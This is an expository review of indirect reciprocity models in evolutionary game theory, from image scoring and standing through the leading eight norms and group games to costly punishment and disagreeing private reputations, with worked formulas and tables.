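Another defence is that many favours cost very little. In the example with errors, defectors catch up once the share of discriminators falls to 29 per cent when c/b is 0.2, but to 15 per cent when it is 0.1. Defectors can never lead unconditional cooperators by more than c per round, so a low cost also slows any collapse and leaves more time for chance to reverse it. But it doesn't make discriminating more rewarding, because a discriminator who refuses saves less and still gives up as much future help. Low costs can thus explain why image scoring survives for long periods in small groups, which agrees with Leimar and Hammerstein's result.

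In 1998, Nowak and Sigmund defended image scoring mainly by arguing that it requires less information. A discriminator needs to know only what the recipient did last time. Under standing, an observer who sees a refusal must also know whether the person refused was in good standing, which depends on how that person treated others. An observer who gets this wrong may treat a justified refusal as selfish, and the mistake can spread. Nowak and Sigmund nonetheless thought standing a good approximation to how indirect reciprocity works in human communities. Image scoring is easier to use, but discriminators still have a reason to stop discriminating.

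### Looking at more than one action

Berger and Grüne (2016) made a better argument for simple information in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*. They noticed that nearly all the analytical work had assumed that donors remember a single action. In their model, a donor sees a random sample of the recipient's past actions and refuses to help if the sample contains too many refusals, regardless of whom the recipient refused.

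Suppose that donors see two of the recipient's past actions, refuse only if both were refusals, and fail in 10 per cent of their attempts to help. The share p of meetings in which residents help then satisfies p = 0.9[1 − (1 − p)²], so p = 0.889. The table compares residents with three rare mutants for b = 5 and c = 1.

| Strategy | Helps in | Receives help in | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
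| Resident, refuses after two refusals | 88.9% of meetings | 88.9% | 3.556 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 90.0% | 89.1% | 3.555 |
| Stricter discriminator, refuses after one refusal | 71.1% | 82.5% | 3.413 |
| Defector | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The residents are stable because the return on one more act of help now depends on the player's record. It is very small for a player with a nearly perfect record, since residents forgive a single refusal, and large for a player who often refuses. The best rate of helping lies between these extremes, and the residents' own rate is close enough to it that no other strategy in the table does better. This stability requires errors, because without them residents and unconditional cooperators would both have perfect records and earn the same.

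However, the margin over unconditional cooperators is less than a thousandth, and in a small population chance would easily outweigh it. With these numbers, the residents are stable only if c/b lies between 0.19 and 0.36. Below that range, unconditional cooperators invade. Berger and Grüne also find that the range of suitable costs can be extremely narrow when errors are rare, although a mixture of two neighbouring degrees of tolerance is stable in many cases where neither is stable alone.

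Their result, as they acknowledge, applies only to strategies that always respond in the same way to the same record. A mutant who ignores records and helps at random in 88.9 per cent of meetings earns the same as the residents, so it can spread by drift, and defectors can then spread too. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin had shown in 2015 that if players see only past actions and can use any strategy, defection is the only stable outcome.

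In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) use the term "scoring dilemma" for the problem that discriminators keep out defectors but not unconditional cooperators. Their model combines games between neighbours with games between strangers. Players belong to small neighbourhoods and play Tit for Tat with their neighbours, copying what the neighbour last did in a local game. They know strangers only through public image scores.

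The two kinds of game protect against different invaders. A defector does as well as its neighbours in local games, because help between them soon breaks down completely, but strangers refuse it. An unconditional cooperator does worse than its neighbours in local games, because it helps them more often than they help it. If players meet neighbours neither too rarely nor too often, neither mutant can earn more than the residents around it. For neighbourhoods of two, some suitable balance exists if and only if

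b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)]

With both error rates at 10 per cent, b needs to be only about 1.4 times c. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that the balance becomes harder to achieve as neighbourhoods grow and can be impossible in large ones. Image scoring survives in their model because people also deal repeatedly with a few neighbours whose behaviour they can see directly.

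## Justified refusal and the eight stable norms

Under image scoring, a discriminator who refuses a defector loses more in later help than the refusal saved, so selection favours players who help everyone. Repeated games with neighbours are one way to protect image scoring. An older remedy is for observers to also consider whom the donor refused. If donors can refuse a bad recipient and keep their good reputation, which theorists call justified defection, discriminators no longer lose by discriminating.

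### Two rounds under three norms

Suppose nearly everyone in a large community is a discriminator, everyone starts with a good reputation, and everyone knows every reputation. In round one, a defector refuses to help a good recipient. In round two, the defector needs help, and a discriminator refuses. If the donor in round two were instead an unconditional cooperator, the donor would help.

Under the standing norm, which Sugden described in 1986, donors lose their good reputation only by refusing to help a good recipient. Stern judging is stricter because a donor who helps a bad recipient also becomes bad.

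| | Image scoring | Standing | Stern judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector, after refusing a good recipient in round one | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Discriminator, after refusing the defector in round two | Bad | Good | Good |
| Unconditional cooperator, after helping the defector in round two | Good | Good | Bad |
| Discriminator's lead over the unconditional cooperator (b = 5, c = 1) | −4 | 1 | 6 |

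The last row depends on what a good reputation is worth. In a long game, a player is a recipient once, on average, between two turns as donor, so a good reputation brings one extra benefit b before the next judgement replaces it. Glynatsi and colleagues prove this for every second-order norm with discriminating players. Under image scoring, the discriminator saves 1 by refusing but loses a reputation worth 5. Under standing, both donors keep their good reputation, so the discriminator is ahead by the 1 saved. Under stern judging, the unconditional cooperator loses 1 by helping and also loses a reputation worth 5.

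Under the standing norm, discriminators do better than unconditional cooperators only when someone has a bad reputation, but occasional errors ensure that there are always a few people to refuse.

These errors do much less damage under standing than under image scoring. If 5 per cent of intended help fails, about 95 per cent of discriminators who use standing keep a good reputation, because a justified refusal doesn't harm the refuser's reputation.

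### How often people must meet, and how well they must see

Leimar and Hammerstein, who criticized image scoring in 2001, also worked out when standing is stable. Their group has n players. In each round chance picks one donor and one recipient from the whole group, and the game lasts m rounds on average. Standing is stable if

ρb > c, where ρ = (m − 1)/(n + m − 1)

The quantity ρ is the number of times that donors can expect to be recipients before their next turn as donor. To see this, call that number E. Another round follows with probability (m − 1)/m. In that round a given player is the recipient with probability 1/n, which adds one to the count, and the donor with probability 1/n, which ends it. Otherwise nothing changes. So

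E = [(m − 1)/m] × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)E]

and solving for E gives ρ. A player who refuses a good recipient saves c, but loses b each time they need help before they can restore their standing. Refusing is therefore a mistake if ρb exceeds c.

With 100 players and 500 rounds, each player is a donor five times on average, and ρ = 499/599, or 0.83. With 100 rounds, ρ falls to about 0.5, so b has to be about twice c.

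Observers can also be wrong about a recipient. Let v be the chance that a recipient who looks bad to the donor is in fact good. A donor who refuses such a recipient saves c for certain, but with probability v the refusal was unjustified and the donor loses ρb in later help. Refusing people who look bad is worthwhile only if c is larger than vρb. Combined with the first condition, this gives

vρb < c < ρb

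With n = 100, m = 500, b = 1 and c = 0.25, the upper limit is 0.83. If v = 0.2, the lower limit is 0.17, so c lies between the limits and standing is stable. If v = 0.5, the lower limit rises to 0.42, which is above c. Donors then do better to help even those who look bad, and the community drifts towards unconditional cooperation, which defectors can exploit. For these values of n, m, b and c, the largest v at which standing is stable is 0.3.

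Low costs helped image scoring survive longer, but they make standing more sensitive to misperception. If the cost c were 0.1 instead of 0.25, v would have to stay below 0.12, because a donor who is unsure about a recipient gains little by refusing.

A v of 0.5 can arise even when observers are usually right. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 are bad and that donors recognise them all, but also mistake 5 per cent of the good people for bad. About 48 good people then look bad, so nearly half of those who look bad are good. The better behaved a community is, the less a donor can rely on a bad reputation. Nowak and Sigmund's worry that standing demands too much of observers therefore has some merit, even though justified defection removes the main weakness of image scoring.

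### The search through 4,096 combinations

Theorists first studied standing and stern judging, two of many possible norms, because they seemed reasonable. In *How should we define goodness?* (2004), Ohtsuki and Iwasa instead checked every deterministic combination of action and assessment rules up to third order.

An action rule has four yes-or-no entries, one for each pair of reputations, and an assessment rule has eight, because each pair can lead to help or refusal. That makes 2¹², or 4,096, combinations of the two rules. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a norm doesn't change how people behave, so each norm has a mirror image among the 4,096.

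Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed public assessment and allowed for errors in execution and assessment. For each combination, they asked whether a rare mutant with any of the other 15 action rules could do as well as the residents. Many combinations were stable, including ones in which nobody ever helps, but only eight, apart from their mirror images, were also highly cooperative. These are called the leading eight.

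Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta (2013), in *Evolutionary stability and resistance to cheating in an indirect reciprocity model*, ran a similar search that also allowed mutants to use different assessment rules. Testing every norm against every other would have taken more than 15 million comparisons, so they first kept only the norms that resisted all mutants with the same assessment rule. When one in ten intended acts of help failed, 10 norms passed at b = 1.2c and 47 at b = 3c, counting each norm and its mirror image as one. All of these norms remained stable against mutants with any other assessment rule, and the eight with the highest payoffs were the leading eight.

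Each player in their model formed a private opinion, but this may add little generality to the result. Observers always saw actions correctly and began with the same opinions, so those who shared an assessment rule had no reason to disagree.

Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta found that when some acts go unseen, players who occasionally refuse to help regardless of the recipient's reputation can sometimes outcompete those who follow the stable norms. Whether honest players resist these cheaters depends on a condition much like Hamilton's rule for help between relatives, with the probability of discovery in place of relatedness.

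### What the eight have in common

All eight norms share these prescriptions:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good, which keeps cooperation going.
- Donors who refuse a good recipient become bad, which identifies defectors.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients and stay good, which makes punishment justified.
- Bad donors help good recipients and become good, which allows an apology.

In *The leading eight*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2006) describe norms of this kind as nice, retaliatory, apologetic and forgiving. In *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, Murase and Hilbe (2023) give a proof showing why weaker requirements fail when errors are rare.

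In a fully cooperative community nearly everyone must have the same reputation, which we can call good. If good and bad people were both common, full cooperation would mean helping both, and defectors could then invade. Good donors must refuse bad recipients. Nearly all donors are good, so if they also helped the bad, a bad reputation would have no consequences.

Bad reputations that arise by mistake must also die out. A single bad player in a good community is equally likely to be a recipient or a donor next. If the player is a recipient, the donor refuses to help, and if observers blame the donor for this, there are now two bad players. If the player is a donor, they help someone good, and if observers accept this as an apology, no bad players remain. The number of bad reputations falls on average only if observers both excuse the refusal and accept the apology. If they do only one of these,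 as under image scoring, existing bad reputations do not decline on average, and new mistakes keep adding to them.

The four principles fix five of the eight entries in the assessment rule. The other three can take either value, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. All three concern donors who meet a bad recipient:

| Norm | Good donor who helps a bad recipient becomes | Bad donor who helps a bad recipient becomes | Bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes | What a bad donor does when the recipient is bad |
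|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | Helps |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuses |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuses |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuses |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuses |

The last column follows from the two before it. A bad donor should help a bad recipient only if helping restores a good reputation and refusing does not, which is true only of L1 and L2.

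Simple standing and stern judging are second-order norms, and the other six are third-order. Under staying, for example, donors who meet a bad recipient keep whatever reputation they had. Under judging, a bad donor can regain a good reputation only by helping a good recipient.

These differences have little effect when everyone agrees on reputations and errors are rare, because bad players seldom meet each other. They matter a lot when people disagree. Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the eight norms are no longer stable once observers hold private opinions and sometimes misperceive actions.

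### Why eight norms need b > c and sixteen need b > 2c

All eight norms are stable when b exceeds c, errors are rare, reputations are public and the game is long. A good donor who refuses a good recipient once and then follows the norm again saves c but becomes bad. Before their next turn as donor, they are a recipient once on average, and they lose b. At that next turn they help, as they would have done anyway, and become good again. The refusal therefore benefits the donor only if c is larger than b.

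No cooperative norm can do better, since helping makes sense only if b exceeds c. Geng and colleagues found the same threshold for their reinforcement learners as under image scoring, and learners who started as defectors could reach any of the eight norms.

Murase and Hilbe found another sixteen deterministic norms, which they call the secondary sixteen, that are fully cooperative and stable, but only if b is more than twice c. These norms also require good donors to help the good and refuse the bad, but they differ from the leading eight in how people recover from a bad reputation. A bad donor who meets a good recipient refuses to help, and becomes good by refusing.

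A donor who refuses a good recipient once now saves c twice, first through that refusal and again at their next turn as donor, when refusing restores their reputation. They still lose b only once, so the norm is stable only if b > 2c. With b = 1.5 and c = 1, for example, a single refusal would save 2 and lose 1.5, whereas under one of the leading eight it would save only 1 for the same loss.

Mistakes also prevent more help under the secondary sixteen. If the community wrongly declares someone bad, that person goes without help once on average before regaining a good reputation. Under the secondary sixteen, that person then also refuses to help an innocent recipient, so a single mistake prevents two acts of help instead of one. This fits Martinez-Vaquero and Cuesta's finding that the leading eight have the highest payoffs even when b is three times c.

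Murase and Hilbe confirmed by enumeration that no other norms of this type are cooperative and stable, however large b is. The count rises if observers may also change the recipient's reputation, for example because they feel sympathy for someone who has gone without help. There are then 2²⁰ deterministic norms, or 524,800 after removing mirror images, and 2,944 of these are cooperative and stable for a large enough b.

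This additional forgiveness lets a community recover faster from mistakes, but it weakens the deterrent. Suppose a community uses one of the leading eight and also restores a bad recipient's good reputation as soon as a donor refuses them. A bad player is equally likely to be a recipient or a donor on their next turn, and either way they are good afterwards. They therefore lose b only half of the time, so the norm is stable only if b > 2c. Murase and Hilbe describe a trade-off in which norms that correct errors quickly need a larger benefit to be stable.

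The enumeration also includes an exception to the principle of justified punishment. Under 128 of the norms, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, while the recipient becomes good. Donors still refuse because helping would also make them bad and would cost c. Observers therefore don't have to excuse refusals if refused people can recover without doing anything, but cooperation then requires a larger benefit, b > 2c.

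### Games with several recipients

Many forms of cooperation benefit a whole group, and a contributor can't choose which members will benefit. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search to such cases using the public goods game. Each member of a small, randomly drawn group pays either 1 or nothing into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a factor greater than 1 but smaller than the group size, then shared equally among all members.

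With three players and a factor of 2, everyone earns 1 if all contribute. A defector in a group with two contributors gets a third of 4, or 1.33, and contributes nothing.

In a three-player game, the other two members can both be good, both be bad, or be one of each. Combined with the player's own reputation, this makes six situations, so a norm has 6 entries for actions and 12 for assessments, which gives 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Wei and colleagues checked them all, with public reputations and each kind of error occurring 2 per cent of the time.

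| Factor by which the game multiplies contributions | Cooperative and stable norms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 656 |
| 1.5 | 250 |
| 1.1 | 128 |
| 1.02 | 24 |

The 128 norms that survive at a factor of 1.1 also have the highest payoffs at a factor of 2, more than 91 per cent of what an error-free community would earn. They follow a principle that Wei and colleagues summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". When both other players are good, a player who contributes is judged good and one who does not is judged bad. A good player who withholds a contribution when exactly one of the others is bad stays good. These rules fix five of the twelve assessment entries and leave seven free, which gives 2⁷ = 128 norms. In four-player games, the same principle gives 2,048 norms.

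Most of this carries over from the leading eight. Both good and bad players should help good people, observers should condemn those who refuse, and a good player should be able to punish without blame. But the donation game doesn't cover groups that contain both good and bad people. One might expect good players to withhold help only if all the others are bad, since otherwise they also harm someone who did nothing wrong.

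A community that followed this more lenient rule could not keep defectors out. A rare defector is almost always the only bad member of its group. If the two good members contributed anyway, the defector would earn 1.33 in every game while the residents earned 1 among themselves. If they stop contributing, a known defector earns nothing. Groups with two bad members are so rare that the rules for them hardly affect whether defectors can invade. If 1 per cent of people are bad, a good player meets exactly one bad co-player in about 2 per cent of games and two in about one game in 10,000.

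Under this principle, refusing to contribute also hurts the third member of the group, which does not happen in the donation game. When a good player fails to contribute by mistake and becomes bad, the community loses that contribution and, on average, two more from the good players in that person's next group. In Wei and colleagues' formula, the loss is therefore about three times the rate of execution errors plus twice the rate at which observers wrongly declare someone bad.

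Under public assessment in the donation game, a community using one of the leading eight always returns to the same share of good reputations. In group interactions, the outcome can depend on the initial share of good reputations for 12 of the 128 norms. Above a tipping point, the community settles in a state where most people are good. Below it, nearly everyone ends up bad and stops contributing. Under these norms, bad players can regain a good reputation only in groups with enough good members, if at all, and such groups hardly ever form when good people are rare. The outcome depends on the starting point only if observers wrongly declare people bad much more often than they wrongly declare them good. For one set of these norms, mistaken bad verdicts had to be more than 20 times as common as mistaken good ones.

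## Payoff conditions when people make mistakes

If errors are rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b exceeds c. The benefit has to be larger if people often fail to help as intended or observers often misjudge them. Glynatsi and colleagues worked out exactly how much larger it must be under public assessment. Their result covers errors of any frequency and every norm of up to third order, including those with probabilistic assessment rules.

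One method is to calculate how much a good reputation adds to a player's expected future payoff. A donor who helps loses c now and is usually more likely to have a good reputation afterwards. Once we know this value, we can tell, without comparing whole strategies, whether helping increases the donor's total payoff.

### What a good reputation is worth

If two residents follow the same norm but one starts with a good reputation and the other with a bad one, their total payoffs can both grow without limit over time. The gap between the totals still settles at a fixed number, which Glynatsi and colleagues call Δv, because the effect of the initial difference wears off.

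The gap is easiest to find for discriminators under a second-order norm. In each round that involves them, players are equally likely to be the recipient or the donor. As recipients, the good player gets b and the bad player gets nothing. Their reputations don't change, so the gap Δv still lies ahead. As donors, both treat the recipient in the same way, and observers ignore the donors' previous reputations, so from then on the two players have the same prospects. Therefore

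Δv = ½(b + Δv) + ½ × 0

which gives Δv = b.

Under a third-order norm, a donor's own reputation can also affect what they do and how observers judge them. The same reasoning then gives

Δv = (B − K)/(1 − s)

Here B is how much more a good recipient gets than a bad one, K is how much more a good donor spends than a bad one, and s is how much more likely a good donor is than a bad one to have a good reputation after their next turn as donor. If s is large, reputations last longer, so a good one is worth more.

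Under the secondary sixteen norms, for example, bad donors refuse where good donors help, so K = c and s = 0 when errors are rare. A good reputation is then worth only b − c. Helping is worthwhile if this exceeds c, so these norms require b > 2c.

### The theorem

Let g be the probability that a donor has a good reputation after helping, minus the same probability after refusing. Both probabilities allow for errors, and g can depend on the reputations of the donor and recipient. Helping then brings the donor gΔv in the long run and costs c.

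According to the theorem, a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if, in each of the four possible combinations of reputations,

gΔv > c where the action rule tells the donor to help, and

gΔv < c where it tells the donor to refuse.

These four inequalities replace a comparison with all 15 other action rules. A rare mutant faces the same four decisions as everyone else, so if the residents' choice is strictly better in each one, every other action rule earns a lower payoff. Glynatsi and colleagues also calculated the payoffs of all 15 mutants for many error rates, and the results matched the theorem.

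Donors who choose at random between helping and refusing can't be part of an evolutionarily stable strategy, because in each situation one action is strictly better unless the two have equal payoffs.

A stable norm can still produce little cooperation. For discriminators under a second-order norm, the theorem requires only that g be above c/b towards good recipients and below it towards bad ones. Suppose that b = 5, c = 1, and there are no errors. Donors who help a good recipient become good with probability 0.9, and donors who refuse one become bad. Donors who meet a bad recipient become good with probability 0.3 whatever they do. Discriminating is stable because g is 0.9 towards good recipients and 0 towards bad ones, while c/b is 0.2. In the long run, 75 per cent of players are good, so donors help in 75 per cent of meetings. If the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 are changed to 0.5 and 0.1,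 discriminating is still stable, but donors help in only 17 per cent of meetings.

### Why first-order norms fail

Under a first-order norm, observers consider only what the donor did, so g is the same in all four situations. Discriminators help good recipients, which requires g to be above c/b, and refuse bad ones, which requires g to be below c/b. Since g can't be both, discriminators can't be an ESS under any first-order norm.

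Leimar and Hammerstein objected to image scoring on the same grounds, but this proof covers every error rate and every probability with which observers might forgive a refusal. It also shows that no other rule by which donors help some people and refuse others can be an ESS. Unconditional cooperation is not an ESS either, so universal defection is the only ESS under a first-order norm.

The proof assumes that reputations are either good or bad and that only the latest action counts, so it doesn't apply to Berger and Grüne's donors, who look at several past actions.

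### Generous scoring

Discriminators under a first-order norm can still tie with their rivals if g is exactly c/b. Schmid, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021), in *A unified framework of direct and indirect reciprocity*, described a norm that achieves this, which they call generous scoring. It is the counterpart of generous tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which players sometimes forgive a partner's refusal. Observers always approve of helping, and they forgive a refusal with probability

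1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b]

With b = 5, c = 1 and an assessment error rate of 5 per cent, observers forgive about 78 per cent of refusals. Helping then raises the chance of a good reputation by 20 percentage points. A good reputation is worth 5, so helping earns 1 on average, which equals c. The next table compares residents with three rare mutants.

| Player | Helps in | Receives help in | Payoff per round |
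|---|---|---|---|
| Resident discriminator | 93.75% of meetings | 93.75% | 3.75 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 100% | 95% | 3.75 |
| Defector | 0% | 75% | 3.75 |
| Player who helps only bad recipients | 6.25% | 76.25% | 3.75 |

When everyone else uses generous scoring, a mutant earns the same as they do. No player gains by switching strategy alone, so generous scoring is a Nash equilibrium. It isn't an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), because nobody loses by switching either, and defectors can spread by chance.

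Once defectors have spread a little, the tie ends and they earn more than residents, because a good reputation attracts extra help only from players who act on reputations. If 10 per cent of the population has drifted to defecting, a good reputation is worth 4.5 instead of 5. Helping then brings in 0.9 and still costs 1, so selection favours defectors. The same happens if unconditional cooperators drift in. Generous scoring therefore also fails Maynard Smith's looser definition of an ESS, which allows a tie only if residents do better than mutants once mutants start to meet each other.

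The probability of forgiving must also be exactly right. If observers in the example forgave 70 per cent of refusals, helping would bring in 1.35, and unconditional cooperators would do better than discriminators. If they forgave 85 per cent, helping would bring in about 0.7, and defectors would do best. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) describe a similar balance in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, where players must forgive enough to keep helping each other despite errors, but not so much that defectors can exploit them.

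Glynatsi and colleagues call any norm with this property an equalizer. A norm is an equalizer if gΔv equals c in all four situations, and second-order norms can also meet this condition. One example is a norm they call cautious scoring, which treats donors who meet a good recipient as generous scoring does. Donors who refuse a bad recipient become bad, and those who help one become good with probability c/[(1 − 2μ)b]. In the example, half of the players are then good at any time, and residents and mutants all earn 2 instead of 3.75. The payoff that an equalizer fixes for mutants can therefore be far below what full cooperation would bring.

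Equalizers are useful mainly for proving that cooperative equilibria exist. *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) uses them to show that full cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium in every two-player social dilemma, even if the players hold private opinions. In the donation game, players need only respond to the other person's last action, but in most other games they must also consider what that person's opponent did in that interaction. In these equilibria, too, mutants can spread by drift.

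### How much error the leading eight can withstand

Simple standing and stern judging are the two second-order norms among the leading eight. Both are stable if and only if

b/c > 1/[(1 − 2μ)(1 − μe)(1 − ε)]

Each kind of error contributes one factor to the payoff condition. If assessment errors occur with probability μ, a donor who helps a good recipient becomes good with probability 1 − μ, and one who refuses becomes good with probability μ. The difference is 1 − 2μ, where μ is doubled because errors both harm helpers and benefit those who refuse. If μ reaches one half, reputations are random and no benefit is large enough to sustain cooperation.

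Perception errors let a refusal pass for help with probability ε, which shrinks the difference by a factor of 1 − ε.

When a donor tries to help and fails because of an execution error, the donor gains no credit but also keeps c. The expected return and the expected cost therefore shrink in the same proportion, and the two effects cancel out. But other people's attempts to help also fail with probability μe, which reduces the value of a good reputation from b to (1 − μe)b.

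The bound comes only from the choice to help good recipients. Refusing bad ones is always best under these two norms, since helping them never gives a donor a better reputation than refusing.

When b is 1.25 times c, both norms are stable if all three error rates are 5 per cent, because b/c then only has to exceed 1.23. Neither is stable if the rates are all 10 per cent, because the minimum rises to 1.54. If only one kind of error occurs, both norms remain stable at the same b/c with assessment error rates of up to 10 per cent, or execution or perception error rates of up to 20 per cent.

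Larger benefits allow much higher error rates. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation can remain stable when all three rates are almost 30 per cent. But donors would then successfully help in fewer than half of their meetings, so stability would benefit the community less.

For the other six norms, the value of a good reputation depends on how many people are good, and the formulas are more complicated. With equal rates for all three errors, they give these minimum values of b/c:

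| Norm | Errors of 5% each | Errors of 10% each |
|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | 1.25 | 1.63 |
| L2, consistent standing | 1.26 | 1.66 |
| L3, simple standing | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| L4 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| L5 | 1.24 | 1.56 |
| L6, stern judging | 1.23 | 1.54 |
| L7, staying | 1.12 | 1.31 |
| L8, judging | 1.12 | 1.32 |

Staying withstands the most error, which agrees with Glynatsi and colleagues' comparison of the eight norms across a range of error rates. Under staying, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad, so a bad reputation lasts longer and people have more reason to avoid one. With each error rate at 10 per cent, a good reputation is worth about 18 per cent more than under simple standing. But mistaken bad reputations also last longer, so about 81 per cent of people have a good reputation at any time, compared with 84 per cent under simple standing. Murase and Hilbe found the same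 trade-off between stability and quick recovery from mistakes.

Standing and consistent standing are the least robust norms. Under both, donors with bad reputations help recipients with bad reputations, who therefore still get some help.

### Why stern judging does well in simulations

Many earlier simulations found stern judging to be the most successful of the leading eight, which is surprising if simple standing is stable under the same conditions. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging benefits from a larger gap between the payoffs of residents and mutants. They averaged the payoffs of all 15 mutant action rules, with b = 1 and each error rate at 10 per cent. Residents were further ahead under stern judging at both c = 0.2 and c = 0.6.

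Most of this difference must come from players who help bad recipients. With c = 0.2, an unconditional cooperator who meets a bad recipient loses an average of 0.18 under simple standing, which is the cost of trying to help. Under stern judging, helping also damages the cooperator's reputation, and the average loss is about 0.76. Defectors do about equally badly under both norms.

In an infinitely large population, where chance plays no role, mutants cannot spread if they earn even slightly less than residents. In a finite population, unconditional cooperators who earn slightly less than residents can still become common by chance, though a larger loss makes this less likely. The explanation is plausible, but the average gives all 15 mutants equal weight, including unlikely ones such as players who help only those with bad reputations.

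### Adding costly punishment

Donors who refuse to help a bad recipient only withhold the benefit b. If they instead give up α of their own payoff to reduce the recipient's payoff by β, a good reputation is worth b + β.

The theorem extends to three actions. In each situation, the action that the norm requires must do better than both of the others. When errors are rare and assessment rules deterministic, cooperative stable norms fall into six classes:

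| What a good donor does to a bad recipient | How a bad donor regains a good reputation | Condition for stability |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | By helping a good recipient | b > c |
| Punishes | By helping a good recipient | b + β > c and b + β > α |
| Refuses | By refusing a good recipient | b > 2c |
| Punishes | By refusing a good recipient | b + β > 2c and b + β > c + α |
| Refuses | By punishing a good recipient | b > 2c − α |
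| Punishes | By punishing a good recipient | b + β > 2c − α and b + β > c |

The top row is the leading eight and the third row the secondary sixteen. The last two rows are odd, since bad donors redeem themselves by harming someone who did nothing wrong. Glynatsi and colleagues interpret this as a costly apology, and the more it costs, the easier it is to sustain cooperation. In the fifth row, a donor who refuses a good recipient saves c immediately. At their next turn they pay α instead of c, so they save 2c − α in total and lose b.

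When errors are rare, the leading eight need only b > c, so a community does not need costly punishment. When errors are common, costly punishment can keep cooperation stable where refusing to help defectors would not be enough. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak examined whether punishment would also make communities better off. They checked all 64 deterministic second-order norms with each of the nine possible action rules, allowing for assessment errors.

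If good donors refuse the bad, cooperation can be stable when

(1 − 2μ)b > c

If good donors punish the bad, it can be stable when

(1 − 2μ)(b + β) > c and (1 − 2μ)(b + β) > α

The condition on α concerns people who help the good but leave the cost of punishing to others. Under these norms, observers also give a bad reputation to donors who don't punish bad people. Punishing is therefore worth its cost if a good reputation is valuable enough.

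Punishment lets cooperation survive more error, but it also reduces payoffs. In Murase (2024), in *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability*, the average payoff per round is (1 − μ)(b − c) under the best norms without punishment, and

(1 − μ)(b − c) − μ(α + β)

under those with it. A share μ of recipients look bad at any time, and each time a donor punishes one of them, the two lose α + β between them. Refusing is therefore always the better arrangement where it is stable, and punishment can be useful only where refusing is not.

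Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2. The payoff formulas give these averages:

| Assessment errors | Good donors refuse the bad | Good donors punish the bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 27% | Not stable | 0.06 |
| 30% | Not stable | −0.05 |
| 40% | Not stable | Not stable |

Universal defection always earns 0. Punishment is therefore the most efficient stable arrangement only when the error rate is between 25 and about 29 per cent, and even then people gain very little. If β is 2.5 or more, no such range exists. This is because errors frequent enough to make punishment necessary also give many people an undeserved bad reputation, so donors punish often and much of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong.

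In a simulation with two groups, one that punished and one that refused, players could move to the other group if its members earned more. The more efficient norm quickly became dominant. But a community that never compares itself with another could keep an inefficient norm for a long time.

Ohtsuki and colleagues assumed that observers always see actions correctly. Murase added perception errors that let a refusal pass for help, which makes punishment look much more useful. Without punishment, cooperation is stable only if (1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)b > c. With punishment, the requirement is

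(1 − 2μ)(1 − ε)(b + β) > c and (1 − 2μ)(b + β) > α

The condition on α doesn't contain ε because, under the most robust of these norms, helping a bad recipient is as blameworthy as refusing to help one. A donor who refuses to help in order to avoid the cost of punishing therefore gains nothing if observers mistake the refusal for help.

If the payoffs are the same, the assessment error rate is 1 per cent and observers mistake 53 per cent of refusals for help, then helping a good recipient improves a donor's chance of a good reputation by 46 percentage points. The improvement is the same with assessment errors of 27 per cent and no perception errors. In both cases, refusing to help people with bad reputations isn't enough to sustain cooperation. With punishment, the average payoff is 0.97 in the first case and 0.06 in the second. It is higher in the first because observers rarely condemn an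 innocent person, so few people are punished. Defectors would often escape punishment, but the possibility of a severe penalty is enough to deter them.

Murase infers that a community may do better to give people the benefit of the doubt in uncertain cases and compensate with harsher punishment. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* found punishment useful when reputations are sometimes unavailable, but leaves open when punishment helps in general.

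Murase's model has no execution errors, which is one reason for caution. If well-meaning donors sometimes failed to help, some of them would get a bad reputation and be punished for it, and the harsher the penalty, the more these mistakes would harm the community.

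## Private opinions that disagree

The payoff conditions for mistakes assumed public assessment. Under private assessment, two observers who disagree about a recipient will often disagree about the donor too, so one mistake can lead to others.

### How one mistake spreads

Suppose A, B and C all use simple standing, under which a donor becomes bad only by refusing to help someone good. They all consider each other good until A misperceives something B does.

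| Event | A's opinion afterwards | B's and C's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| B helps C, and A mistakes the help for a refusal | B is bad | Everyone is good |
| A meets B and refuses to help | B is bad, so the refusal was justified | A is bad, because B is good |
| C meets A and refuses to help | B and C are both bad | A is bad, so the refusal was justified |

After a single misperception, A thinks badly of B and C, and they think badly of A, although all three followed the same norm. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) use a similar three-person example in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. Under public assessment, the mistake would do little harm because everyone would excuse A's refusal and B could soon regain a good reputation.

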